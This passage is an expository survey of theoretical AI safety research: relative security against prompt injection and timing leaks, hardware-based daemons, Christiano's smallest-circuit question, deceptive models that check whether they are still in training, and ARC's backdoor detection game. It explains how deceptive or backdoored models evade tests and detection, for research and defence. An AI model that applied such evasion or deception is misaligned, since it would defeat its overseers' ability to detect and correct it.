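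Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal. This comparison avoids the need to write a separate release policy for each task.

Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar gains the attacker nothing, because a meeting request would have produced the same reply. If the attacker also obtains a password reset code, the agent fails the test, because no meeting request would have revealed one.

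Dongol proved that a simple defence is enough under certain assumptions, including that each injection causes only a single tool call. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor must have permanently withdrawn every tool that an injection could misuse. An agent without its email tool also can't answer the meeting request, but the test doesn't count this as a failure because the reference agent has lost the tool too. A monitor that blocks everything therefore passes the test, much like Meyer's checker that rejects every program.

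Relative security also does not help against a backdoor in the plan itself. Both agents follow the same plan, so any information the plan leaks counts as intended under the test.

### Leaks through timing

The timing of messages may be harmful even if their contents are harmless. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice's agent is allowed to send only the exact reply she has approved, and each approval covers one message. In an email, an attacker tells the agent to send a piece of private data instead, and the agent tries to do so before sending the reply.

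If the private data differs from the approved reply, the monitor blocks the attempt and the agent sends the reply at the planned time. If the two are identical, the monitor lets the attempt through, which uses up the approval, so the agent's planned message then fails. The attacker receives one message with the same text either way, but in the second case it arrives a step early, so the attacker can infer that the private data matches the reply. Dongol proved that the agent is relatively secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who can also time them.

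TACIT has a similar gap. A function without capabilities can't send a secret, but it can run for longer when the secret has a certain value, and an observer can measure the delay. Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee. They also exclude outside programs that the agent is allowed to start, since the Scala compiler can't control them.

The processor can add leaks that are not in the program. To save time, modern processors guess which branch a program will take and start running it early. If the guess is wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work can leave traces that affect how long later memory accesses take. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks read secrets from such traces. Researchers first developed relative security for this problem, using a processor that never guesses ahead as the reference.

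### Daemons that act through the hardware

A language's guarantees depend on the machine behaving as the language describes, for example by changing a value in memory only when the program writes to it. In a row-hammer attack, a program can break this condition by repeatedly accessing the same rows of a memory chip, which flips bits in neighbouring rows that it has no permission to change. Ordinary memory access needs no special capability, so restricting access to files and network connections wouldn't prevent the attack.

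Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes Cartesian daemons from non-Cartesian ones. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* explains that Cartesian daemons keep to the system's intended inputs and outputs, as when a predictor behaves well during training and then gives harmful forecasts. Non-Cartesian daemons use other routes, such as row-hammer or a security hole that lets the model reach the outside world.

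Restricted languages can stop many non-Cartesian daemons, because code with no network capability has no ordinary way to open a connection, but they can't stop a daemon that acts through physical effects missing from the language's description of the machine. Kosoy has suggested running an AI system under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. The hardware would then handle only encrypted values, making it very hard for a daemon to produce a chosen physical effect. However, the method is extremely slow, and it doesn't protect against a Cartesian daemon, whose harmful forecast is in the output that the user decrypts and reads.

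## Christiano's question about the smallest circuit

Restricting what a program can access doesn't stop a daemon from doing harm through its answers. Another idea is to allow programs of any form but restrict which of the programs that solve a problem may be used. In *Open question*, from 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. A proof that it can't would cover every smallest circuit, so people could rely on one without understanding it.

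Christiano suspected that smallest circuits are free of daemons but had no proof. Christiano thought the question didn't matter much in itself, because practical training methods strongly favour simple models, not just efficient ones. But the question resembles more important problems, and people have unusually strong intuitions about it.

### Short programs and small circuits

The worry is clearest for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no real computer can run. It considers every program that reproduces the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts by weighted vote. A program's running time does not affect its weight. Christiano was fairly sure that daemons are a real problem for this method, and attributed the problem to "too much compute".

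Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, explains the argument in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* Some very short programs are powerful searchers with very simple goals, and with unlimited time they can do all the reasoning a daemon needs. Few very simple goals match what the user wants, so the shortest program that does well on a hard enough task probably has some other goal.

A circuit has no loops, so each gate computes once and a longer computation needs more gates. A daemon has to use some of them to decide whether to predict well, and during selection the answer is always yes. Christiano's intuition is that we could replace those gates with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, would do equally well, and could never decide to stop predicting well.

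The same reasoning gets rid of the backdoor in `even`. A correct circuit needs one gate, which reverses the last bit. The backdoored version has to read all 64 bits, which takes at least 63 gates with two inputs each. Suppose someone tests both circuits on a thousand random numbers and, if both get every answer right, keeps the smaller one. K will almost certainly not be among the thousand, so both circuits pass, and the tester keeps the harmless one because it is smaller. If a circuit has a separate part for recognising triggers, and no test sets it off, deleting that part always gives a smaller circuit with the same test results.

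The hard cases are daemons with no separate part to delete.

### An agent that simulates another agent

Christiano also put the intuition another way. A daemon that solves a problem must do some real work on it, so it should contain a smaller circuit that does only that work. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, explored the idea in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*

Agent A wants a rocket that will reach Neptune. A can think about rockets directly, or simulate an alien civilisation, B, and ask B for a design. B may have good reason to supply one that works, but the rocket might also carry robots that pursue B's goals. Taylor found it odd that A would learn more by thinking about B thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

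In Taylor's toy model, a rocket design is a string of bits. The design works if a hash function (a scrambling function that is hard to reverse) turns it into a string that starts with 100 zeros. It is treacherous if the first bit of the design is 1. B knows two working designs, one harmless and one treacherous. A knows neither and cares more about getting a working rocket than about avoiding treachery.

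B sends the treacherous design. A checks the hash, confirms that the design works, and uses it. A can see that the first bit is 1, but changing that bit would scramble the hash, and finding another working design by trial and error would take about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) attempts.

If A could see both designs, it would ignore B's message and use the harmless design. Since A runs the simulation, that design is already somewhere in A's computation. A gets a bad result only because it treats B as a source of messages instead of using everything B computes. Taylor thought it might be possible to design a reasoner that learns from every fact computed inside it. That could fail if simulating agents with other values is the most efficient way to learn certain facts and those facts can't be read directly from the agents' thoughts. A commenter added that extracting the facts might take unreasonably long.

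This last problem doesn't affect Christiano's question, because choosing the smallest circuit means considering every way to extract the knowledge, including ways that would be hard to find. In the toy model, a circuit could keep B's search for designs and drop the gates that B uses to decide which one to send. Without those gates, a circuit that always outputs the harmless design is just as small as one that always outputs the treacherous one, so size favours neither.

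Taylor later became less optimistic. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* argues that the most efficient agents will contain daemons and devote resources to suppressing them, much as whales do with cancer. If an agent consists of subagents that have their own subagents, every level needs protection. If protection added 10% at each of ten levels, total resource use would be about 2.6 times as high. The argument is informal, and one commenter objected that the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover.

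### What would the theorem say?

Christiano considered the lack of a clean definition of "daemon" the most serious difficulty. Even "optimisation" has no agreed definition.

One commenter in the discussion suggested that a circuit contains a daemon if it does more optimisation than its problem requires, but also found a flaw in this definition. Suppose the problem is to predict a powerful agent whose behaviour includes random noise, and a roughly correct prediction is good enough. The smallest circuit won't use gates to memorise the noise. It will therefore pursue the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does, and so count as containing a daemon.

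Christiano didn't think the definitions had to come first, and expected attempts at a proof to produce better ones. A less ambitious goal was to find an argument that captures why people worry about daemons but clearly doesn't apply to smallest circuits. This would prove nothing about the circuits, but it would remove the known reason for concern.

### Obfuscated daemons

The second difficulty is that the parts of a computation can be tangled together. The natural way to prove the claim is to give a recipe that turns any daemon into a smaller circuit that solves the same problem. If someone has obfuscated the daemon, no efficient recipe can do this, which rules out most of the obvious strategies. (Christiano and colleagues later proved a related limit on detecting backdoors in obfuscated programs.)

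However, as one commenter pointed out, the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists, not that anyone can find it. Mathematicians often prove existence claims about circuits without finding an example. For example, there are 2^(2^64) different yes-or-no functions of 64 bits and far fewer small circuits, so almost all of these functions need enormous circuits. Claude Shannon used this kind of counting argument in 1949, without identifying any of the functions that need them.

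Obfuscating a circuit normally adds gates, so the original is a smaller circuit with the same behaviour, even if nobody can recover it. A daemon obfuscated in this way is therefore never the smallest circuit. But the original may still contain the daemon, and a proof would have to cover that case as well as circuits that are tangled simply because they are so compact, with no simpler original.

### Problems that already contain an agent

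Some problems seem solvable only by circuits that contain an agent. The discussion of *Open question* gives the example of training a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. An accurate predictor has to contain something like the opponent, who is an adversary.

The commenter added a twist to address the objection that we asked for an adversary and got one. The later games differ from the training games, and the opponent knows this. During training, the opponent plays as a different agent would, one that looks for strategies whose best reply is most vulnerable to a counter-reply. The smallest accurate circuit contains this agent too. We win the training games, but when the games change, the agent in our circuit deceives us and we lose.

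The program that simulates any machine its user describes is another such case. The commenter's version of the problem requires each of the machine's first steps as output, so if the machine simulates a person, even the smallest circuit must carry out the person's reasoning.

Christiano accepted that the theorem would have to exclude such cases by assuming that the problem is "generic" and has no goal-directed agent built into it. That is reasonable, since the agents in these circuits come from the problem, not from the preference for small size. But "generic" then also needs a definition, and the assumption might exclude many useful problems, such as Christiano's own example of predicting what people will do, which involves agents.

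### Small circuits that search

Hubinger's 2019 counterexample, which came out of work at OpenAI with guidance from Christiano, uses a large collection of tasks such as "classify this image, given these training examples". The tasks don't need to involve an agent. Hubinger assumes that the smallest circuit that does well on average across these tasks is a learning algorithm, which searches for a good model and then runs it. Hubinger also assumes that the search finds a deceptive model on at least one task.

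The proof then combines the collection into a single task. If there are N tasks, draw one at random and carry it out. A circuit's expected score is

(score on task 1 + score on task 2 + … + score on task N) / N,

which is the same average as before. The same circuits therefore reach the required score, and the same one is smallest. On the combined task, the smallest circuit is deceptive for some inputs.

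Christiano's intuition fails here because the preference for small size applies to the circuit that searches for models, not to the models it finds. If the circuit looks for simple models because they usually fit the data best, the problem with Solomonoff induction recurs in the models it finds. Hubinger remarks that the circuit is in a sense solving the task as well as it can, but still isn't safe.

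The proof is very short and relies almost entirely on its assumptions. A commenter noticed that it never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work for any other property, and that it never uses the fact that the circuit searches. Hubinger agreed, but replied that the story about search makes the assumptions plausible.

The main objection to their plausibility is that people search when they don't know the answer. If the best model for each task exists, a circuit could have it built in and skip the search, just as a daemon's circuit could skip to "yes". Hubinger replies that a table of answers grows with every new task while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so with enough tasks the algorithm is smaller. This reply is more convincing for circuits than for ordinary programs, because a program can look up one entry and ignore the rest, but every entry in a circuit's table takes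 up gates. Hubinger suggests finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function as an example of a problem where search seems hard to beat.

The critic still expected the smallest circuit to be a set of very good shortcuts rather than a table or a general search. Nobody has settled this, and the answer may differ between collections of tasks.

Christiano found the counterexample reasonably convincing, but asked whether the search for small circuits is ever responsible for a daemon, or whether something else is always the cause. In Hubinger's example, the cause is the inner search, which has no penalty on computation.

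If the outer search is harmless, the inner one might be able to use the same method. Suppose a model makes a long-term forecast by searching for a predictor and running it. A person who has to judge the forecast before the outcome is known has no better evidence than how the model arrived at it. If that person knows that penalised searches are safer, they will rate a forecast from such a search more highly, so training will push the model to penalise its own searches as its designers did. This depends on penalised searches performing as well as ordinary ones, and Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether the approach could work at every level.

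### Upstream and downstream daemons

Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, used human evolution to raise a different problem. Dai considered the smallest circuit that matches humans at leaving descendants in some range of environments. Working out from first principles that eating helps would be wasteful, so the circuit would do better to want tasty food and allies directly. It would then go on wanting them in new environments where they no longer lead to descendants.

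In reply, Christiano distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that leads to good performance during training, as the desire for food leads to descendants. A downstream daemon pursues something that good performance leads to. For example, it might perform well because it wants to survive and only good performers do.

The "skip to yes" argument works only against downstream daemons, which have to reason from their own goals back to the task. A smaller circuit could leave this reasoning out. An upstream daemon doesn't need this reasoning, and its goal is a shortcut that saves gates, so choosing the smallest circuit may well favour it.

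Christiano thought that upstream daemons were much more likely but much easier to deal with, because trying the system in a wider range of situations should reveal where its goal differs from the user's. Testing is far less useful against a downstream daemon, which is an adversary and will wait for the first chance to defect unnoticed. Christiano described a common view among researchers that daemons begin upstream and become downstream as they grow more capable, but wasn't sure that there is a clear distinction between the two.

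### Finding the smallest circuit

Even if smallest circuits were proven free of daemons, someone would still have to find the smallest circuit. *The Non-Hardness of Approximating Circuit Size* (Allender, Ilango and Vafa, 2021) describes the standard version of this problem, which is to decide whether some circuit with at most s gates computes a function, given the number s and the function's complete table of answers. A proposed circuit is easy to check against the table, but a fast general algorithm for the problem would break every one-way function, and with them most modern cryptography.

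As of 2021, nobody had proved that the problem was NP-complete. In 2023, Ilango gave strong evidence that it is by proving a hardness result for circuits with access to a shared random function.

"Fast" here is relative to the size of the table, which for a function with 64 input bits would fill about two billion gigabytes. A more realistic version, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also defines, supplies only some labelled examples and asks for a small circuit that fits them. This is close to training a model with a penalty on size. Complexity theorists have proved that this version is NP-hard under randomised reductions.

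An older argument for its difficulty no longer works. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME*, by Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, cites a 2020 proof that the version with examples is hard if the exponential-time hypothesis is true. Under that hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps on n variables for some fixed c above 0. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The new 3-SAT algorithm is still far from polynomial, and Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) lists P versus NP among the problems AI hasn't solved, so the NP-hardness result remains good evidence of difficulty.

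In practice, then, people would have to use a circuit that is only nearly the smallest, and the intuition about daemons is much weaker for such circuits. If the smallest circuit has a billion gates, one that is 1% larger has ten million extra gates, and a comparison with K needs fewer than 150.

### Penalties on size and running time

Developers usually fix a neural network's size before training it, so every model that training can reach takes about the same time to run, and a daemon can use any spare capacity without adding to that time. A training process with a "speed prior" instead favours models that compute less. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* surveys the idea and gives four versions of Christiano's conjecture, which measure a program's efficiency by its average number of steps, its worst-case number of steps, its number of gates, or the length of the longest path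 through its circuit. According to the survey, many of the arguments on both sides lack formal proofs.

According to the survey, Paul Colognese argues in *Deception I ain't got time for that* for penalising a program's average computation across inputs rather than its maximum. If a program may use 1,000 steps on any input and an easy input needs only 100, it has 900 left for planning a deception. Using those steps would raise the program's average and therefore its penalty.

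*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three designs for a model that pursues goals:

- The honest model stores a good approximation of the training goal and pursues it.
- The fast deceiver stores the same goal, but first checks whether it is still in training, for example by looking for the factors of a huge number that nobody can yet factor.
- The slow deceiver stores only a very simple goal of its own. Each time it runs, it works out again that it should play along, and what playing along requires.

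The fast deceiver is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest model, so it loses on both counts, if only just. The slow deceiver is shorter but slower. If the penalty is a program's length plus λ times its running time, the honest model beats the slow deceiver when

λ × (time to work out the training goal) > (length needed to store it).

A strong enough penalty on time therefore favours honesty. The post argues that looking up a stored fact usually takes less time than working it out again, because a search has to consider wrong answers along the way, but describes this as a vague intuition. A commenter objected to the model's basic assumption that a program consists of a general search routine and a replaceable goal. Nobody knows how to train a network that keeps the two separate. The comparison also leaves out models that acquire a bad goal early in training and then protect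 it.

Some experimental evidence suggests that strong penalties make models perform worse. As a network gets larger, its accuracy on new data often improves, then declines, then improves again, a pattern called double descent. Accuracy is lowest around the point where the network is just large enough to fit all its training data. The smallest network that fits the data is at exactly this point, so it would be one of the least reliable choices. According to the survey, however, size may be the wrong measure, because networks of different depths can perform equally well. Penalising depth instead might limit step-by-step planning without much loss of accuracy.

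Hubinger's counterexample also applies to these penalties, unless the inner search favours fast models too. The survey describes several attempts to make it do so. One used a toy search that runs many programs in turn, a step at a time, but its behaviour changed too abruptly to analyse. Another allowed only circuits in which no gate's output feeds more than one other gate, but these were too weak for interesting problems. A third gave the model an explicit choice between answering directly and starting a search, but it assumed that tasks divide neatly into subtasks.

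A penalty on each run's computation also does little to prevent deception in a model that can store information between runs, because the model can compute a deceptive plan once, or a little at a time, and reuse it in every later run.

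## The backdoor detection game

Christiano's question about the smallest circuit is still open, partly because nobody has a clean definition of a daemon. Backdoors are easier to define. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, used their definition to set up a game between an attacker who plants a backdoor and a defender who must notice when an input triggers it. The same rules apply to any class of functions, so researchers can ask whether restricting the model of computation helps the defender. Restricting it to decision trees helps a great deal. For general Boolean circuits, a defender with realistic computing time can do no better than guess, unless some widely held beliefs about cryptography are wrong.

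### The rules

The game needs a class of functions that take n bits and answer 0 or 1, such as all decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves. It also needs a tolerance ε. Play then goes as follows:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class and a probability distribution over inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger t.
3. The attacker, who now knows t, chooses a backdoored function g from the same class. It must differ from f at t, but on a random input the two may differ with probability at most ε.
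4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or g with t.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

The defender wins by accepting f with the random input or by rejecting g with t, and guessing wins half the time. If the attacker's g breaks the rule in step 3, the defender automatically wins when given g with t. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, including those who know the method.

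The defender gets the complete description of one function and can run it on as many random inputs as time allows, but never sees the other function. A defender who had both could run them on the input and compare the outputs.

The defender has to judge only this one input, not the whole function. That is enough if the attacker can tamper only once, because the defender can screen every input from then on.

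### Why chance picks the trigger

Step 2 of the game is odd, since real attackers choose their own triggers. But without some rule of this kind, nothing distinguishes the original function from the backdoored one. An attacker could take any two functions that nearly always agree, pick an input on which they differ, and call either one the original.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing t. Suppose the order were reversed, and take the class of functions that return 1 on exactly one 64-bit number and 0 on all others. The attacker could choose the f that returns 1 only at t, and a g that returns 1 only at some other random number. In effect, f would have the backdoor and g would be the version with it removed. The two functions differ on just two inputs out of 2⁶⁴. The defender receives either f with a random number, or g with t. Either way, the defender gets a function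 that returns 1 at one random number, together with a second, unrelated random number. Because the two cases look exactly the same, no defender can beat guessing, even with unlimited time.

Under the actual rules, the attacker has to commit to f before the trigger is chosen. Suppose f outputs 1 only at a. The random trigger t is almost certainly a different number, so g has to output 1 at t. The defender can then reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the given input, and will almost never be wrong.

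ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to the paper, describes the random trigger as a simple proxy for whatever distinguishes a harmful model from a harmless one. That difference is much harder to write down. The quality of the proxy matters a lot when the attacker is a training process instead of a person.

### Defenders with unlimited time

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

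The functions "is x at least c?", with one function for each c, have VC dimension 1. On any single input, some choices of c give yes and others give no, but on two inputs, say 3 and 8, no choice of c gives yes for 3 and no for 8. The functions "is x between b and c?" have VC dimension 2. They can produce all four combinations of answers on two inputs, but on three inputs, no choice of b and c gives yes for the outer two and no for the middle one. The class of all functions of n bits has VC dimension 2ⁿ. ARC notes that the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

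Write d for the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence lies between

1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2,

except that it never falls below one half. It therefore tends to 1, as the inputs get longer, exactly when dε tends to 0. In the usual notation, ε must be o(1/d).

For a class with d equal to one million and backdoors that change one answer in a billion, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If the backdoors may change one answer in a million, no defender can win noticeably more than half the time.

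A simple attack sets the upper limit. The attacker picks d inputs on which the class can produce every combination of answers, then gives one of them nearly all the probability and each of the others ε. The attacker chooses f's answers on those others at random, and makes g by flipping the answer at t alone. Flipping one random answer leaves the set just as random, so whenever the input is one of these d − 1, the defender can only guess.

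### Predicting what the original would have answered

The lower limit comes from a defender that tries to predict the original function's output on the given input. If the prediction differs from the given function's output, the input is probably a trigger.

To make the prediction, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the given function, and learns from these examples. A classical method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth needs m − 1 examples to get the error rate down to d/m. More examples improve the prediction, but they also make it more likely that the backdoored function is wrong on one of them.

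The defender therefore keeps each batch of examples fairly small, with m just above 1/(5ε), so that a batch contains a wrong label at most one time in five. The defender repeats the procedure on fresh batches and takes a majority vote. Because the batches are independent, the chance that wrong labels spoil a quarter or more of the votes shrinks quickly as votes are added, and with 2,800 votes it is below one in a million. The learning method can still make errors of its own. In the example with a million dimensions, each batch has about 200 million examples, each prediction is wrong at most 0.5% of the time, and the defender loses at most about 1.5% of games.

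This works on the backdoored `even`. Random 64-bit numbers will practically never include K, so a learner that considers only `even` and versions of it with one wrong answer will predict correctly on K. When the input is K, the program returns "no" but the learner predicts "yes", so the defender rejects the input. Hiding K behind a one-way scrambling function doesn't prevent this, because the defender never reads the program's code.

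Intuitively, a backdoor this rare forces the attacker to choose a very strange function, and learning from samples produces a more normal one. Christiano and colleagues show that the defender can also pick a random function from the class, favouring those that agree closely with the given one, and compare the two functions' answers. The results are the same up to logarithmic factors.

Unfortunately, the method by Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time.

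### Defenders with limited time

A class is efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any desired confidence in polynomial time, provided ε is below some fixed polynomial limit. The limit is needed because even a defender with unlimited computing time loses when the backdoored function differs from the original too often.

The voting method becomes fast if a fast learning algorithm replaces the slow one, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. Leslie Valiant defined this kind of learning in 1984, and it is now called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning. A class is efficiently learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution, and produce a rule that is very likely to be right on nearly all new inputs. One such class consists of the functions that output 1 when certain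 bits are all 1. The learner starts with a list of every bit and crosses off any bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1.

The reverse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a random oracle, an imaginary device that gives a random but fixed answer to every question. In one such class, each function has its own key and computes its outputs by querying the oracle on the key and the input together. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function, because examples of its outputs reveal nothing about the others. But any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a g that nearly always agrees with f, and the defender wins by accepting everything.

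This victory means little, because there are no backdoors to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore add functions that may have one special case, written into the description as "on this input, answer that". The attacker can then always plant a backdoor, and the defender can catch it by checking whether the given input is the special case, just as one can spot `if x = K` in the readable version of `even`. Learning is still infeasible, so no learning-based defender can do this. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists without an oracle if one-way functions exist.

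### General circuits

If one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing on polynomial-size Boolean circuits, even when the two functions differ on a single input. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a program that rewrites circuits without changing their behaviour, so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from.

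Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied assumptions. The theorem therefore means that no fast detection method can work on all circuits, unless one of the assumptions fails. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that constructions using this kind of obfuscation are still far from practical. Anyone is therefore unlikely to meet the attack that the theorem describes soon.

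Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find a small circuit that fits any set of examples. Circuits would then be efficiently learnable, and so efficiently defendable.

A defender with unlimited computing time would win this version of the game almost every time. The VC dimension of a class can't exceed the number of bits needed to describe one of its functions, which here is polynomial in n, while the share of bad inputs is only 2⁻ⁿ. The circuit's description contains all the information the defender needs, so the only obstacle is the time it takes to extract it.

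The defender also benefits from having a specific input to examine. Detection can be harder without one, because Bogdanov and colleagues prove that some neural networks can contain backdoors that cannot be found by inspecting the weights.

### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Decision trees of polynomial size are a natural class for which detection is easy, at least when all inputs are equally likely. The defender could use learning here too, because such trees can be learned efficiently by a learner that chooses its own inputs, and a defender who has the tree can run it on any input. Christiano and colleagues didn't know of an efficient way to learn these trees from random examples.

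But a much faster method uses no examples. The defender runs the tree once on the given input and counts how many different bits it reads before reaching a leaf. If the count is too high, the defender rejects.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 2⁻⁸⁰, and the defender rejects at 40 questions or more. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 40 with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, because it has to match 40 bits. Deeper leaves are even less likely. With at most 1,000 leaves, the probability that a random input reaches any leaf this deep is at most

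1,000 × 2⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one in a billion. This is the false alarm rate when the defender receives the original tree.

Now suppose the defender receives the backdoored tree with the trigger. Let a be the number of bits the original tree f reads on the trigger t, and b the number the backdoored tree g reads. Together they read at most a + b different bits. Any other input that matches t on those bits follows the same path through both trees, and ends at the same two leaves. Those leaves give different answers, since f and g differ at t. So f and g also disagree on every one of these matching inputs, which make up at least a share 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. The rules allow disagreement on at most ε, so

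2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ ≤ 2⁻⁸⁰, and therefore a + b ≥ 80.

At least one of the two leaves must be at depth 40 or more. The leaf in f is very unlikely to be that deep, because t is a random input chosen after f, and a random input reaches such a leaf only one time in a billion. If the leaf in f is shallower, a is at most 39, b is at least 41, and the defender rejects. Both kinds of error therefore have a probability of at most about one in a billion.

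The argument would fail if the attacker could choose the trigger t. The attacker could then start with a tree that has a very deep leaf, pick a trigger that reaches it, and make g by cutting that branch short. The trigger would reach a shallow leaf in g, so the defender would accept it.

For example, the backdoored `even`, written as a decision tree, needs one test for half of all inputs and two for another quarter, but all 64 for K.

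A tree with 1,000 leaves is small enough that someone could also list its deep leaves in advance and inspect them. So the result matters more as an example of a different kind of defence than as protection for decision trees. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it is based on how the function computes its answer. It uses only the input being checked, whereas the voting defender relies entirely on the function's behaviour on other inputs.

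### A formula in which nothing looks unusual

Thomas Read found a Boolean formula that defeats the same strategy. A Boolean formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate. The defender would run the formula on the given input and reject if any gate received a combination of values that would be very rare on random inputs.

The original function answers 1 when the last two bits, x(n−1) and xn, are both 1. The backdoored one, written as a loop to save space, is:

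```
y = x1
for i = 2, 3, ..., n-1:
    y = (y or (xn and xi)) and xi
answer y
```

If xn is 1, each round sets y equal to xi, so the final answer is x(n−1), which matches the original function. If xn is 0, each round leaves y at 1 only if y was already 1 and xi is also 1. The final answer is then 1 only if all the bits from x1 to x(n−1) are 1, whereas the original function gives 0. The two formulas therefore differ on exactly one input, a row of 1s followed by a 0.

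With 64 bits, the trigger is one input in 2⁶⁴. Yet on random inputs, every gate receives each of its four combinations at least one time in eight, because half of all inputs have xn equal to 1, and on those the gates receive varied bits. On the trigger, each gate also receives a common combination. Only the whole series of combinations is rare, so a defender who checks one gate at a time will miss it.

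Multiplying out the brackets gives an equivalent formula that looks suspicious, because one part of it outputs 1 only when x1 to x(n−1) are all 1. A random 64-bit input meets that condition with probability 1 in 2⁶³. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before checking it. But nobody has shown that some rewriting would expose every backdoor of this kind, and multiplying out brackets can make a formula exponentially longer.

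### The open question about shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues asked whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. In such a circuit, the longest path through the gates grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. These circuits compute the same functions as formulas of polynomial size, so Read's example is one of the obstacles. The circuits are not efficiently learnable if discrete cube roots are hard to compute, a standard assumption related to the RSA cryptosystem. Under that assumption, a defence would have to use something other than learning.

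Nobody appears to have answered the question as of December 2026. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a more general version as a central theoretical challenge. The challenge is to find any natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Random functions with a special case are too artificial to count, and decision trees don't qualify because a learner that chooses its own inputs can learn them.

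| Class of functions | Efficiently learnable? | Triggers efficiently detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Functions that answer 1 on exactly one input | Yes | Yes |
| Random-oracle functions with one special case | No | Yes, by reading the special case |
| Decision trees of polynomial size, all inputs equally likely | Yes, if the learner can choose its inputs | Yes, in one run of the tree |
| Circuits of logarithmic depth | No, if discrete cube roots are hard | Unknown |
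| Circuits of polynomial size | No, if one-way functions exist | No, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

In its agenda, UK AISI proposes another restriction, in which a small circuit that people understand calls on larger parts that they don't. Most encryption needs large circuits, so UK AISI asks whether this restriction would change the known results on how hard backdoors are to detect.

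### Getting the right answer without finding the trigger

Detecting a trigger is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose someone wants to know whether x is even but has only the backdoored `even`. They can pick a random 64-bit number u and compute v, whose bits are 1 where x and u differ and 0 elsewhere. x is even exactly when u and v are both even or both odd. So they can run `even` on u and v instead of x, and conclude that x is even if the two answers match.

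This works even when x is K. Each of u and v is completely random on its own, so the chance that either one is K is at most 2 in 2⁶⁴. The user gets the right answer for K from the backdoored program without learning about the backdoor.

Computer scientists have used this method to correct faulty programs since the 1980s. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply it to trained models and compare it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose the true answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. To get an answer at x, the user picks two random points on a line through x, chosen so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary input. The user runs the model on both points and extrapolates from the two outputs to estimate the answer at x, then repeats this several times and takes the median estimate.

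The number of runs doesn't depend on n, while learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But to get within δ of the right answer, the basic method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on most inputs. A similar method works for polynomials. For a class of Boolean functions that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce an entire clean model.

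An older defence averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input. In their 2022 work on undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that this neutralises their backdoors if the model is smooth enough. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that an attacker who targets one particular input can corrupt the model's answers on all inputs near it, with no noticeable loss of overall accuracy. Their method avoids this by running the model on points spread over the whole range of inputs.

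The assumptions here are almost the reverse of those in the detection game. The attacker can choose which input to attack, which is much more realistic, but has no influence over the task. The defender must know in advance how the inputs are distributed and that the true answers have a simple form, such as being nearly linear. It isn't clear that anyone knows this for a task like judging whether a tax return is fraudulent.

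### Backdoors planted through training data

The theorem about circuits assumes the attacker has full control over the backdoored function. Many attackers can only add examples to a model's training data and hope the model learns to respond to a secret phrase. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limit on the attacker makes a big difference.

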